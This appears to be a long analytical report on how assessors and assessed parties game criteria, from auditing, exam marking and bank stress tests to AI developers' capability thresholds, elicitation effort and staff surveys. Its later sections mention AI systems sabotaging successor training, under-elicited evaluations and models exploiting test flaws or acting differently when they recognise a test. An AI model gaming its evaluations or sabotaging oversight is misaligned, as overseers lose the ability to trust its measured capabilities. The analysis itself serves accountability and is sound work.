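Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002), in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to recall clients who they believed had tried to manage their earnings, or shape the profit they reported. The auditors described 515 attempts. Managers tended to structure transactions where a standard was precise and to rely on unstructured ones where it was imprecise, and auditors were less likely to demand a correction in both cases.

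The survey also found that auditors more often demanded a correction when an attempt raised the current year's profit, when the sum was large enough to matter and when the client was small. They may have been more lenient towards large clients because they feared losing those clients' fees, although large companies may also prepare better arguments.

Managers also sometimes tried to *lower* the current year's profit, more often where standards were imprecise or the transaction unstructured. A company might exaggerate its expected losses in a good year and release the excess in a bad one. According to The CFO's *Measuring not massaging*, a trade-press account of the survey, such "cookie-jar" reserves were among the most common abuses, and auditors let 56% of all attempts stand. In 21% of attempts, they felt the client had shown compliance with the standards, and in 17% they could not find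 evidence to refute the client's position. The article reports 2,630 attempts and the paper 515, so the article's percentages need some caution. If they are roughly right, auditors often gave way because the burden of proof fell on them, which is a weakness of judgment under any vague standard.

The survey covers only attempts that an auditor noticed and remembered, so it misses any that deceived the auditor completely. It also cannot show how many attempts each kind of standard provokes, because precise and vague standards apply to different parts of a company's accounts.

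Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, ran two experiments with chief financial officers (CFOs) that held the reporting decision constant and changed the standard. The CFOs were less likely to report aggressively under a less precise standard than under a more precise one. They also agreed with one another more under the less precise standard, which is surprising because a common defence of detailed rules is that they make companies' accounts easier to compare.

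A strong audit committee, the group of directors that oversees a company's accounts, made CFOs less aggressive under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one. Oversight may make up for the loopholes in a precise rule. The lack of an effect under the less precise standard is harder to interpret, because CFOs were already cautious under it and may have left the committee little to restrain.

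The survey and the experiments are consistent if a vague standard discourages some attempts but makes the remaining ones harder to stop. A CFO who stays on the right side of 90% can prove compliance, while one who relies on a judgment about risk may worry that an auditor, a court or a regulator will later disagree. That worry would explain why CFOs in the experiments showed restraint. The restraint could fade outside the experiments, because participants had no bonus or share price at stake, and a CFO who applies a vague standard for ten years learns how much the auditors will accept.

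### Teachers who mark their own pupils' exams

High schools in New York used to mark their own pupils' Regents examinations, which the state uses as exit exams. Pupils needed 65 to pass. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Education, pupils were five times as likely to score exactly 65 as 64 on the English exam, and 14 times as likely on the history exam.

If equal numbers of pupils really earned each mark, and every extra 65 started as a 64, teachers raised about two-thirds of the 64s in English and 87% of those in history. These are upper limits, because some of the extra 65s probably started lower. A 2016 version of the main study, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, estimates that teachers inflated about 40% of scores near the cut-offs.

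The manipulation appeared to end after New York later moved to centralised marking. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) used this and other reforms to estimate how an inflated score affected a pupil. It raised the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by roughly 10. They suggest the extra marks kept weaker pupils from dropping out, while stronger pupils moved on without a solid grasp of the introductory material.

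The teachers' leniency therefore had some good results. A pupil who scores 64 knows about as much as one who scores 65, and a teacher who treats them alike may be correcting for an arbitrary cut-off. But the rest of the state's pupils depended on their own teachers being as generous, and a pass no longer meant that the pupil had reached the standard.

Teachers in Chicago cheated more when a bad score threatened their school. Teachers in New York may have manipulated scores even without such a threat. The Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York* quotes analysts who thought that manipulating scores "may have been a 'cultural norm'". The manipulation often spared pupils a retake or the loss of a more advanced diploma. Teachers who want their pupils to pass resemble the generous assessor in the economic models, who undermines an incentive without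 receiving anything in return.

Centralised marking removed the connection between the marker and the pupil, but it probably did not remove judgment, since somebody still has to decide what an essay is worth. The Gujarat audit reform also aimed to separate the assessor from the party being assessed, and in both cases a regulator could pursue that aim without rewriting the standard.

### Different supervisors for the same bank

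Bank supervisors have much more discretion than exam markers. They review a bank's loans, capital and management, and sum up their opinion in a confidential rating. If the rating reflected only the bank's condition, it should not depend on which agency did the review.

Under American law, federal and state supervisors take turns examining certain banks at fixed intervals. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that both gave the same bank under identical rules. Neither the bank nor the agencies chose the timing, so a difference in ratings that follows the rotation probably comes from the supervisors.

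*Inconsistent Regulators* found that federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as the state supervisors they alternated with, who reversed some of this by raising ratings more often. The version listed by Stanford's business school also reports that banks disclosed worse asset quality under federal supervision. The banks were probably describing their loans more frankly, since a change of supervisor would not itself make the loans worse.

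The difference alone does not show which supervisors were right, since federal supervisors could have been too harsh. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks were more likely to get into severe distress later where state supervisors had been relatively lenient. This suggests that the lenient ratings concealed risk. It does not prove that leniency caused the distress, because a supervisor may be lenient with a bank that already faces trouble in a weak local economy.

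The study attributes the gap to state supervisors' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. It found no support for corruption as a cause, including the "revolving door", in which supervisors go easy on banks that might later employ them. If this is right, the rules on gifts and later jobs recommended in the influence models would not have closed the gap, because a supervisor who puts more weight on local lending than on the bank's safety needs no inducement to be lenient.

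State officials objected to the findings. The professional association of state bank supervisors sent the researchers formal comments on their working paper (CSBS 2012). American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports a complaint that two of the four economists worked for the Federal Reserve System, itself a federal supervisor. Because the ratings are confidential, outsiders could not easily repeat the analysis, and one of the economists said he could not have done it without colleagues who had access. The rotation makes the design strong enough that researcher bias is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the reason for the gap remains open to dispute.

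### The Federal Reserve's secret stress tests

The US Federal Reserve used both secrecy and discretion in its stress tests of large banks, and has since given up much of both. A stress test estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who opposed the recent changes, traces the history in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). He worked at the Treasury when the government ran the first test in 2009. That test found that 10 of 19 institutions needed more capital, $75 billion in all, and nine of the 10 raised what they needed from private investors within six months.

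From 2011, the Fed used its own models to estimate large banks' losses, and its supervisors assessed how well each bank planned for its capital needs. The Fed could object to a bank's plans on either ground and restrict the bank's payments to shareholders. A bank could therefore meet the capital requirement and still fail because supervisors distrusted how it arrived at its figures.

Banks complained that this qualitative assessment was subjective, and that the whole process was unpredictable and separate from their ordinary capital requirements. In 2020 the Fed dropped the qualitative objection, made the assessment part of routine supervision and used the test result to set a capital requirement called the stress capital buffer. If the test showed a bank's capital falling from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets, and a year of planned dividends came to another 0.5%, its buffer would be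 3.5%. The minimum buffer is 2.5%. Barr says that in retrospect the change may have made the exercise less valuable, because the Fed now considers fewer facts about each bank.

The Fed continued to withhold the full details of its models, but it published an annual description of its methods and phased in important changes over two years, so banks knew a good deal about them. Barr argues against full publication because a real crisis arrives without warning, and because it would be like handing out the exam questions in advance.

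Some banks had gamed the test anyway by buying "macro hedges" in the late 2010s. These were short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. Renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive. Banks could use these hedges without knowing the Fed's equations because they only had to expect the imaginary recession to be deep, which they could infer from the minimum peak of 10% for unemployment in the Fed's guidelines.

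According to Barr, the Fed eventually dealt with the hedges through supervision. The formula gave a bank credit for owning a hedge, but a supervisor could ask whether the bank would be able to keep it in a crisis. This is a useful example of supervisors using discretion to correct for a flaw in a fixed criterion, but it comes from an official defending the Fed's discretion, and he does not say how many tricks supervisors missed.

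### Publishing the models

Bank trade associations sued the Fed in December 2024 for using partly hidden models to set binding requirements. They argued that it should publish its models and scenarios as proposals and take comments on them. The Fed announced that it would do so, both in anticipation of the case and in response to it. In October 2025 it proposed to publish full model documentation and scenarios every year, and to invite comment on the scenarios and on any material change to the models. To make time for this, it would test balance sheets from 30 September instead of 31 December, according to a staff memo (Federal Reserve, 2025).

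The strongest argument for publishing the stress test models is that secrecy also hides the regulator's mistakes. If a secret model overstates the risk of one kind of loan, every bank has to hold too much capital against it, and nobody outside the regulator can point out the error. Stephen Miran, a Fed governor who supported the proposal, wrote that the test "has not yet faced the rigorous testing that disclosure and public comment will provide", according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*. The biggest banks had long sought such changes. Hintze (2026), in *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'*, reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expected them to improve market discipline, fairness and effectiveness.

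Barr (2025) replied in his dissent, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, that banks would use the details to find assets whose risk the models underestimate and buy more of them. Suppose the Fed's model expects a 2% loss on a type of loan in a recession, and a bank's own analysts expect 5%. A bank that knows both numbers can hold more of these loans without holding enough capital for them. If many banks do this, they will all own the same riskier-than-modeled asset when a recession comes. Barr also expected banks to adjust their balance sheets to look safer for the test and to use more temporary hedges.

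He thought the comment process would weaken the test. Banks would object to every assumption that makes them hold too much capital but not to those that let them hold too little, so successive corrections would lower the requirements. He called this a one-way ratchet. Independent researchers could use the published models to point out errors that set requirements too low, but they have far less money at stake and so less reason to do the work.

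Barr also estimated that the proposed changes to three of the models would have raised the banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. That increase would have come from more lenient modelling, not from gaming. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset much of it. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model would use the banking industry's own estimates, which banks would have a reason to make more optimistic. The Fed acknowledged that gaming would increase, but neither it nor Barr estimated by how much, so their central disagreement is based on argument and a few past examples.

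Barr preferred to separate the stress test from capital requirements. Ordinary regulation would set each bank's buffer by formula, and the Fed would run varied, partly secret tests to learn about risk. Because the result would matter less to a bank, the bank would have less reason to distort it. The drawback would be a cruder formula that ignored many differences between banks, and supervisors could impose a special requirement on a bank only in exceptional cases.

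In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze the buffers until 2027 so that it could first revise its models in response to comments. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented again, because the frozen buffers would not reflect the banks' latest risks. The Federal Reserve announced in June that all 32 banks had stayed above their minimum requirements in that year's test, but the result did not affect how much capital they had to hold.

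The Fed adopted the final rules on 30 September 2026. The vote was 6 to 1, with Barr again opposed (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals, according to TNOnline's Brazilian report of the Fed's announcement, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste*. The Fed will seek public comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes together to roughly halve the year-to-year swings in requirements without materially altering the total. Averaging does little to discourage a temporary hedge, because the hedge would still lower the bank's buffer, by half as much but for two years instead of one.

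Another change makes gaming harder. Each year, the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two hypothetical market shocks and count whichever loss is larger. A bank will therefore gain little by protecting itself against only one of the shocks.

The trade associations dropped their lawsuit on 3 December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*). The 2027 test will be the first to use models revised after public comment, and it could provide some of the missing evidence on gaming. The Fed or outside researchers can see whether banks moved into the assets that the models treat most leniently by applying the same models to balance sheets from before and after October 2025, when the Fed published the details.

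## What AI developers' own documents show about pressure on thresholds

The Federal Reserve is separate from the banks it tests, but at an AI developer, the executives who apply a criterion can also propose changing it. Under Anthropic's frontier safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safely below each capability threshold. The officer also made judgment calls on what the policy meant, and the two proposed amendments for the board to approve.

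A developer writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, and decides how hard to try to get the model's best performance. It can affect the result through each of these choices, though it may not use them that way. The evidence is most detailed for Anthropic, which publishes a log of its revisions and its reasons for them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks. A developer that published less would leave less evidence, regardless of how it behaved.

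Version 2.2 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 dealt with misuse and theft by criminals and other groups without state backing. Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4, which would have had to stop states from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The policy had four main thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What crossing it required |
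|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme | ASL-4, as Anthropic expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks from models pursuing the wrong goals |
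| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, and probably a written case |

### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy, which the company published on 24 February 2026. The same day, he gave his own account of what had gone wrong under the old policy.

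Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 threshold within two years. Staff generally took the policy to mean that the company would then have to secure its models against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing AI development, possibly for years, or by prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have done the company extreme damage. He expected little public benefit, since competitors would carry on and the evidence of danger would convince few people.

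Karnofsky wrote that under these conditions there was an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, and also pressure to declare that its safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it were not there.

Karnofsky's account of the pressure is credible because the policy was his main job and the admission does not flatter Anthropic, his employer. It is weaker evidence on whether the pressure changed any decision, because people who reason their way to a convenient answer usually believe the reasoning. He had also been arguing since February 2025 for removing the commitments that caused the pressure, and his account supports that argument. He named no model that Anthropic would have assessed differently without the pressure. His account shows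 that there was a motive for gaming and that someone inside the company noticed it, but it does not show that gaming occurred.

Karnofsky did describe a milder distortion, which resembles the chemical plant that neglects training to work through its checklist. The push for ASL-3 security concentrated effort on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems. He worried that Anthropic had therefore invested too little in dull, general security work that protects against many threats. The company also made its models highly resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) on a few dangerous topics, and he was unsure whether moderate resistance on many topics would have been better. This is one participant's impression, and he still thought the limits on outgoing data were a reasonable bet.

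### Wording thresholds and choosing tests

A threshold stated in words leaves a lot to whoever turns it into a number. Anthropic defined the "dramatic acceleration" in AI R&D-5 as one year in which the effective computing power behind the world's best model grew as much as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective computing power counts better methods as if they were extra computing power. The company estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold each year, with better algorithms multiplying that by 2.8 and improvements made after training by another 3. Together, these give about 35-fold growth a year, or roughly 1,200-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

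The factor of 3 was an informal estimate. If Anthropic had estimated 2 instead, the yearly rate would have been 23.5 and the threshold about 550, a little under half as high. Nothing suggests that the company chose the larger figure to get a higher threshold, but outsiders have little way to check an informal estimate that affects the threshold this much.

The wording that replaced AI R&D-5 in 2026 had a similar problem. A model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) chose the first meaning that April, and its revision log describes the change as a clarification with little effect on the substance. The first meaning probably sets a higher threshold, since researchers who work twice as fast may still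 have to wait for the same computers. In May the company also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, to "better track the threat model of concern". The log shows that Anthropic reworded its own thresholds, but not that it did so to avoid a result.

Anthropic has also gained more freedom to choose its tests. The first version of its policy, from 2023, relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It explained that fixed tests might miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. A developer can't train a model to pass tests that nobody has chosen yet, so the change removed one way to game the thresholds. But it also allowed Anthropic to choose its tests after seeing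 what the model could do.

The same revision downgraded a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. Crossing the threshold used to require stronger safeguards, but would now only prompt more testing. Anthropic said it no longer believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, called for ASL-3. The company also disclosed that it had already replaced the tasks in its autonomy test, although the old policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It considered the new tasks a stronger test. An outsider could check that claim if Anthropic had run both tests on the same model.

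### How hard the testers try

Elicitation matters because a low-effort test can make a capable model look safe. If a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of single attempts, a tester who gives it ten independent attempts will see at least one success about 65% of the time. Version 2.2 required testers to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal the model. They had to test model versions without the safety training that could hide an ability, and consider the extra training, software tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker might use.

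Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model write out its reasoning. The company had noted these gaps in an internal report and thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low. This is a documented case of under-elicitation, but nothing indicates that testers held back to get a lower score.

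Another fixed criterion may have been part of the cause. The policy required a full round of tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods. It finished one round three days late to improve its elicitation, then extended the interval to six months.

The 2024 revision also removed two numerical rules. One set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. The other required a safety margin, so that tests would raise an alarm while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in effective computing power. Anthropic had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and it said that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence. The new policy asked testers to match the effort they expected from real attackers. That may be closer to what matters, but a reviewer can check whether a company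 used 1% of its computing power much more easily than whether its testers tried as hard as a real attacker would.

Results from Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026, point the other way. According to *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum analysis of Anthropic's report on the model, one experimental set of supporting software helped the model speed up a program 427-fold. The threshold on that task was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. A developer that wanted a low score would have had good reason not to try the experimental software, or not to publish the result.

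### Reading an ambiguous result

Pressure can influence a decision about a threshold more when the test results are ambiguous. In its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had approached its thresholds but might or might not have crossed them. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. The company had also supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

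This ambiguity makes Karnofsky's account more worrying. If two honest assessors could disagree about the same results, a company under pressure can choose the convenient reading without changing any figures. His claim that Anthropic made no unreasonable calls is also less reassuring, because a wide range of calls would have been reasonable.

Version 2.2 guarded against this by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. The weakness of this rule was that Anthropic also decided what evidence was sufficient.

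Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests for the AI R&D-4 threshold. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company therefore based its conclusion about the threshold mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Five people initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

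The survey had several features that favoured a reassuring result:

- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If two of the other 11 had misread the question in the reassuring direction, nobody would have found out.
- The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced a unanimous "unlikely".
- The survey's title named the safety level at issue, and its first line told staff that their answers would be a main input in ruling that level in or out. One table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

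Because of its earlier experiments with software developers, METR also doubted that people accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research. It had no reason to think that the follow-up conversations had put strong pressure on staff, though it saw only summaries of them. The survey could easily have produced a convenient answer to a harder question, but in this case the answer was probably right.

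Other commentators also judged the release decision separately from the process behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who did not expect the model to be dangerous but saw clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure among the staff. In his second post on *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its process was "breaking down".

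The motive to game this result was also weaker than it looks. Crossing AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about the risks of the model acting on wrong goals. Anthropic had already promised to write reports to the AI R&D-4 standard for every later frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, explaining that it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. It had in effect accepted the main obligation without conceding that it applied. The staff survey would be much more troubling if it were used to rule out AI R&D-5, because the company believed that crossing that threshold could mean a pause.

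### The footnote of May 2025

Anthropic amended its policy on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3 for the first time. The amendment, which Anthropic logged as a minor revision, narrowed the group of attackers the security standard had to stop. Before, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government or under its control. The new footnote excluded every "sophisticated insider", defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Employees who neither had such access nor could request it remained in scope.

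Critics doubted that the change was minor. The policy did not explain which systems "process model weights", so the exclusion might have covered a large share of the technical staff. They also pointed out that organised criminals, whom the standard still had to stop, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop an employee may not be able to stop a criminal using that employee's login. The change also weakened an informal check. Staff can most easily judge security by asking themselves how they would steal the weights, but under the new footnote the company could meet its standard even if someone with access saw a way to do it.

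Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. It said the weapons danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The relatively small number of employees capable of stealing a model did not change the risk much. For AI R&D-4, the company feared that an AI system would sabotage its work from inside, which does not require theft.

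The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete. Critics answered that someone might steal a valuable model for commercial or political reasons and let it spread, and that anyone could then remove its safeguards. A stolen model that could do a junior researcher's job might also speed up a less careful developer's work. Anthropic's argument from the small number of employees involved would be easier to assess if the company had said how many could request access.

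The timing is a more serious concern because the policy required ASL-3 security once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If the measures in place in May met only the narrower standard, then without the footnote the company would have broken its policy. But it might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too expensive to keep, or its lawyers and engineers might have noticed an unclear phrase only when they applied it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened.

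Karnofsky's later account partly supports the critics. He recalled that some people at Anthropic had understood ASL-3 to mean that even sophisticated technical staff with authorised access could not steal the weights, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available. Others had understood it as a lower bar, which he believed the company probably met even without its new limits on outgoing data. The footnote settled this disagreement in favour of the lower bar. This is a documented case of a developer narrowing a standard shortly before having to meet it, so it belongs on the top rung of the ladder, rewriting the criterion. It does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard, or that the change made its models less secure.

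### Replacing the AI research thresholds

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Within two weeks, Anthropic had removed the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces two thresholds for automated research with one. The new threshold applies when a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, which was how Anthropic had previously defined AI R&D-5. The policy drops the lower threshold, which was set at the level of an entry-level researcher. Williams and Freund point out that it also drops the commitment to write an affirmative case when that threshold is reached.

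The higher threshold, AI R&D-5, also binds Anthropic much less than before. Crossing it had required at least ASL-4 security. The new policy recommends roughly that level of security for the industry, but Anthropic no longer commits to reaching it alone. Its own commitments once the threshold is crossed include research projects on protecting models from the best-resourced attackers, logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and external review of its Risk Reports.

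The new policy keeps part of the purpose of AI R&D-4 in a new category, which covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out serious sabotage, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors. Such systems may appear before AI research is fully automated. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

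Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was that one careful developer might pause while others went ahead, leaving the least careful to set the pace. It also considered some of the later requirements nearly impossible to meet, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". Another reason, according to Williams and Freund and consistent with Karnofsky's account, was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold.

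Anthropic also said it had decided against keeping the thresholds and defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, because this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Few outsiders would have noticed such easy definitions, since the company had never fully defined those levels. Openly dropping the commitment counts against the simplest account of gaming, in which a developer keeps up the appearance of a strict rule, but it still lightened the company's obligations.

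Critics focused on the broken promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that Anthropic's requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". He still preferred that Anthropic admit the change openly rather than quietly break the policy later. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first because they thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details, partly because the pause had always been conditional. Since 2024, an escape clause had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. They expected that relying on this clause would have given Anthropic a further incentive: to argue that each new model added little to the risk from other developers' models.

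Three of Anthropic's revisions loosened a requirement shortly before it might have mattered. Two were the footnote and the 2026 rewrite. In the third, in March 2025, the company dropped a commitment to define its tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It released its first ASL-3 model less than two months later. Anthropic explained that thresholds do not fall neatly into levels, and promised to reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The online newsletter Obsolete took a less generous view, titling its article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

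The timing may be innocent, because people tend to find the faults in a rule when they are about to apply it. Karnofsky had also been pushing for the rewrite for a year, so the awkward result for Opus 4.6 probably did not prompt it. But if Anthropic had simply been discovering honest mistakes, it should also have found that some of the requirements it was about to face were too weak. The log does contain additions, such as the threshold for helping state weapons programmes, but in these three cases the requirement that was about to apply became easier to meet. Three cases are too few to settle the matter, but they are what we would expect from Karnofsky's account of the pressure.

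### Declarations that a developer could have avoided

In May 2025, Anthropic came close to declaring that a model had crossed a threshold while the evidence was still unclear, which a developer that simply gamed its thresholds would not do. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 when it could no longer rule out that the model crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, though it had not established that it did. Nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

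The precaution took substantial money and effort. Anthropic built classifiers, AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers, and had to run them on its commercial systems. Customers complained when the filters blocked harmless requests, and staff had to decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered Anthropic's models on their own platforms had to apply the same rules. In the policy, Anthropic also expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees, counting related work. Karnofsky believed Anthropic's models would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like this policy.

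Anthropic could activate its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards for Opus 4 without much disruption. It described the burden on its operations as reasonable. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had started putting the safeguards in place before it had a model that needed them, and it released Opus 4 at the same time as it announced them. The announcement also supported its reputation for caution, which helps a company that markets itself partly on safety.

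OpenAI has made similar declarations under its own framework, which has levels named High and Critical. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These restrictions presumably cost OpenAI some business with security professionals, but it could still begin releasing its flagship model two days after the declaration, and a Critical rating is also advertising for the model's capability.

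These declarations show that developers do not always find a way to deny that a model has crossed a threshold. They are consistent with developers being more willing to declare a crossing when the resulting requirements are easier to meet. Karnofsky concluded that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. ASL-3 turned out to be achievable, and Anthropic applied the stricter standard to its own model. Karnofsky did not consider the requirements at CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 anywhere near achievable, and he felt pressure to deny that a model had reached those thresholds.

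The most informative case would be a developer declaring a threshold crossed when doing so obliges it to stop, but none of the declarations above had that consequence. Under its new policy, Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has contained the risk and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In most other circumstances, it can now admit that a model is dangerous without triggering a pause, which should make the admission both easier to make and easier to ignore.

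### Legal lines drawn in computing power

Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic notes that governments in both places have begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk.

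A fixed line of this kind gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations. Cutting the run by 6% would bring it under the European line with little loss of ability. If many companies did this, models should bunch just below 10²⁵, as cars bunch just above a tax threshold. However, developers often keep their training figures secret, so outsiders have to estimate them. If those estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model just below the line could appear anywhere from half of it to almost twice it, and the estimates would not show the bunching.

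Nothing in the policies and logs described above shows a developer keeping a model below either line on purpose. The leading companies have little reason to, because the laws mainly require them to assess risks, report incidents and publish documents, much of which they already do, and they could lose their place at the frontier by training a smaller model. The temptation is greater for a smaller company whose next model would only just cross the line. The 10²⁵ line is also only a presumption, since the European Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose one.

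Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to run its full set of tests when a model's effective computing power was at least four times that of the last fully tested model, or after six months of other improvements. Splitting the growth into small steps would not have avoided the tests, because the comparison was always with the last fully tested model. Three increases of 1.6 times each, for example, multiply to 4.1. Effective computing power also counts better methods, which the legal thresholds ignore, so it should follow a model's abilities more closely. But Anthropic described how to measure it as an open research question. Regulators can ask for records of how many operations a training run used, whereas this trigger depended on the developer's estimate.

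## Tests of AI models that have been fitted, selected or recognised

The best evidence of distorted scores comes from public tests of AI models, most of which reward high scores, whereas a danger threshold gives a developer a reason to want low ones. A developer can game a test by fitting a model to it or by submitting whichever version happens to do well. A model can also distort its score without any gaming by the developer, either by exploiting a flaw in the test that the developer never wanted it to exploit or by behaving differently because it recognises the test.

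### Publishing the best of many scores

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, giving more credit for wins against strong opponents. Its ranking has greatly influenced the press and the AI industry.

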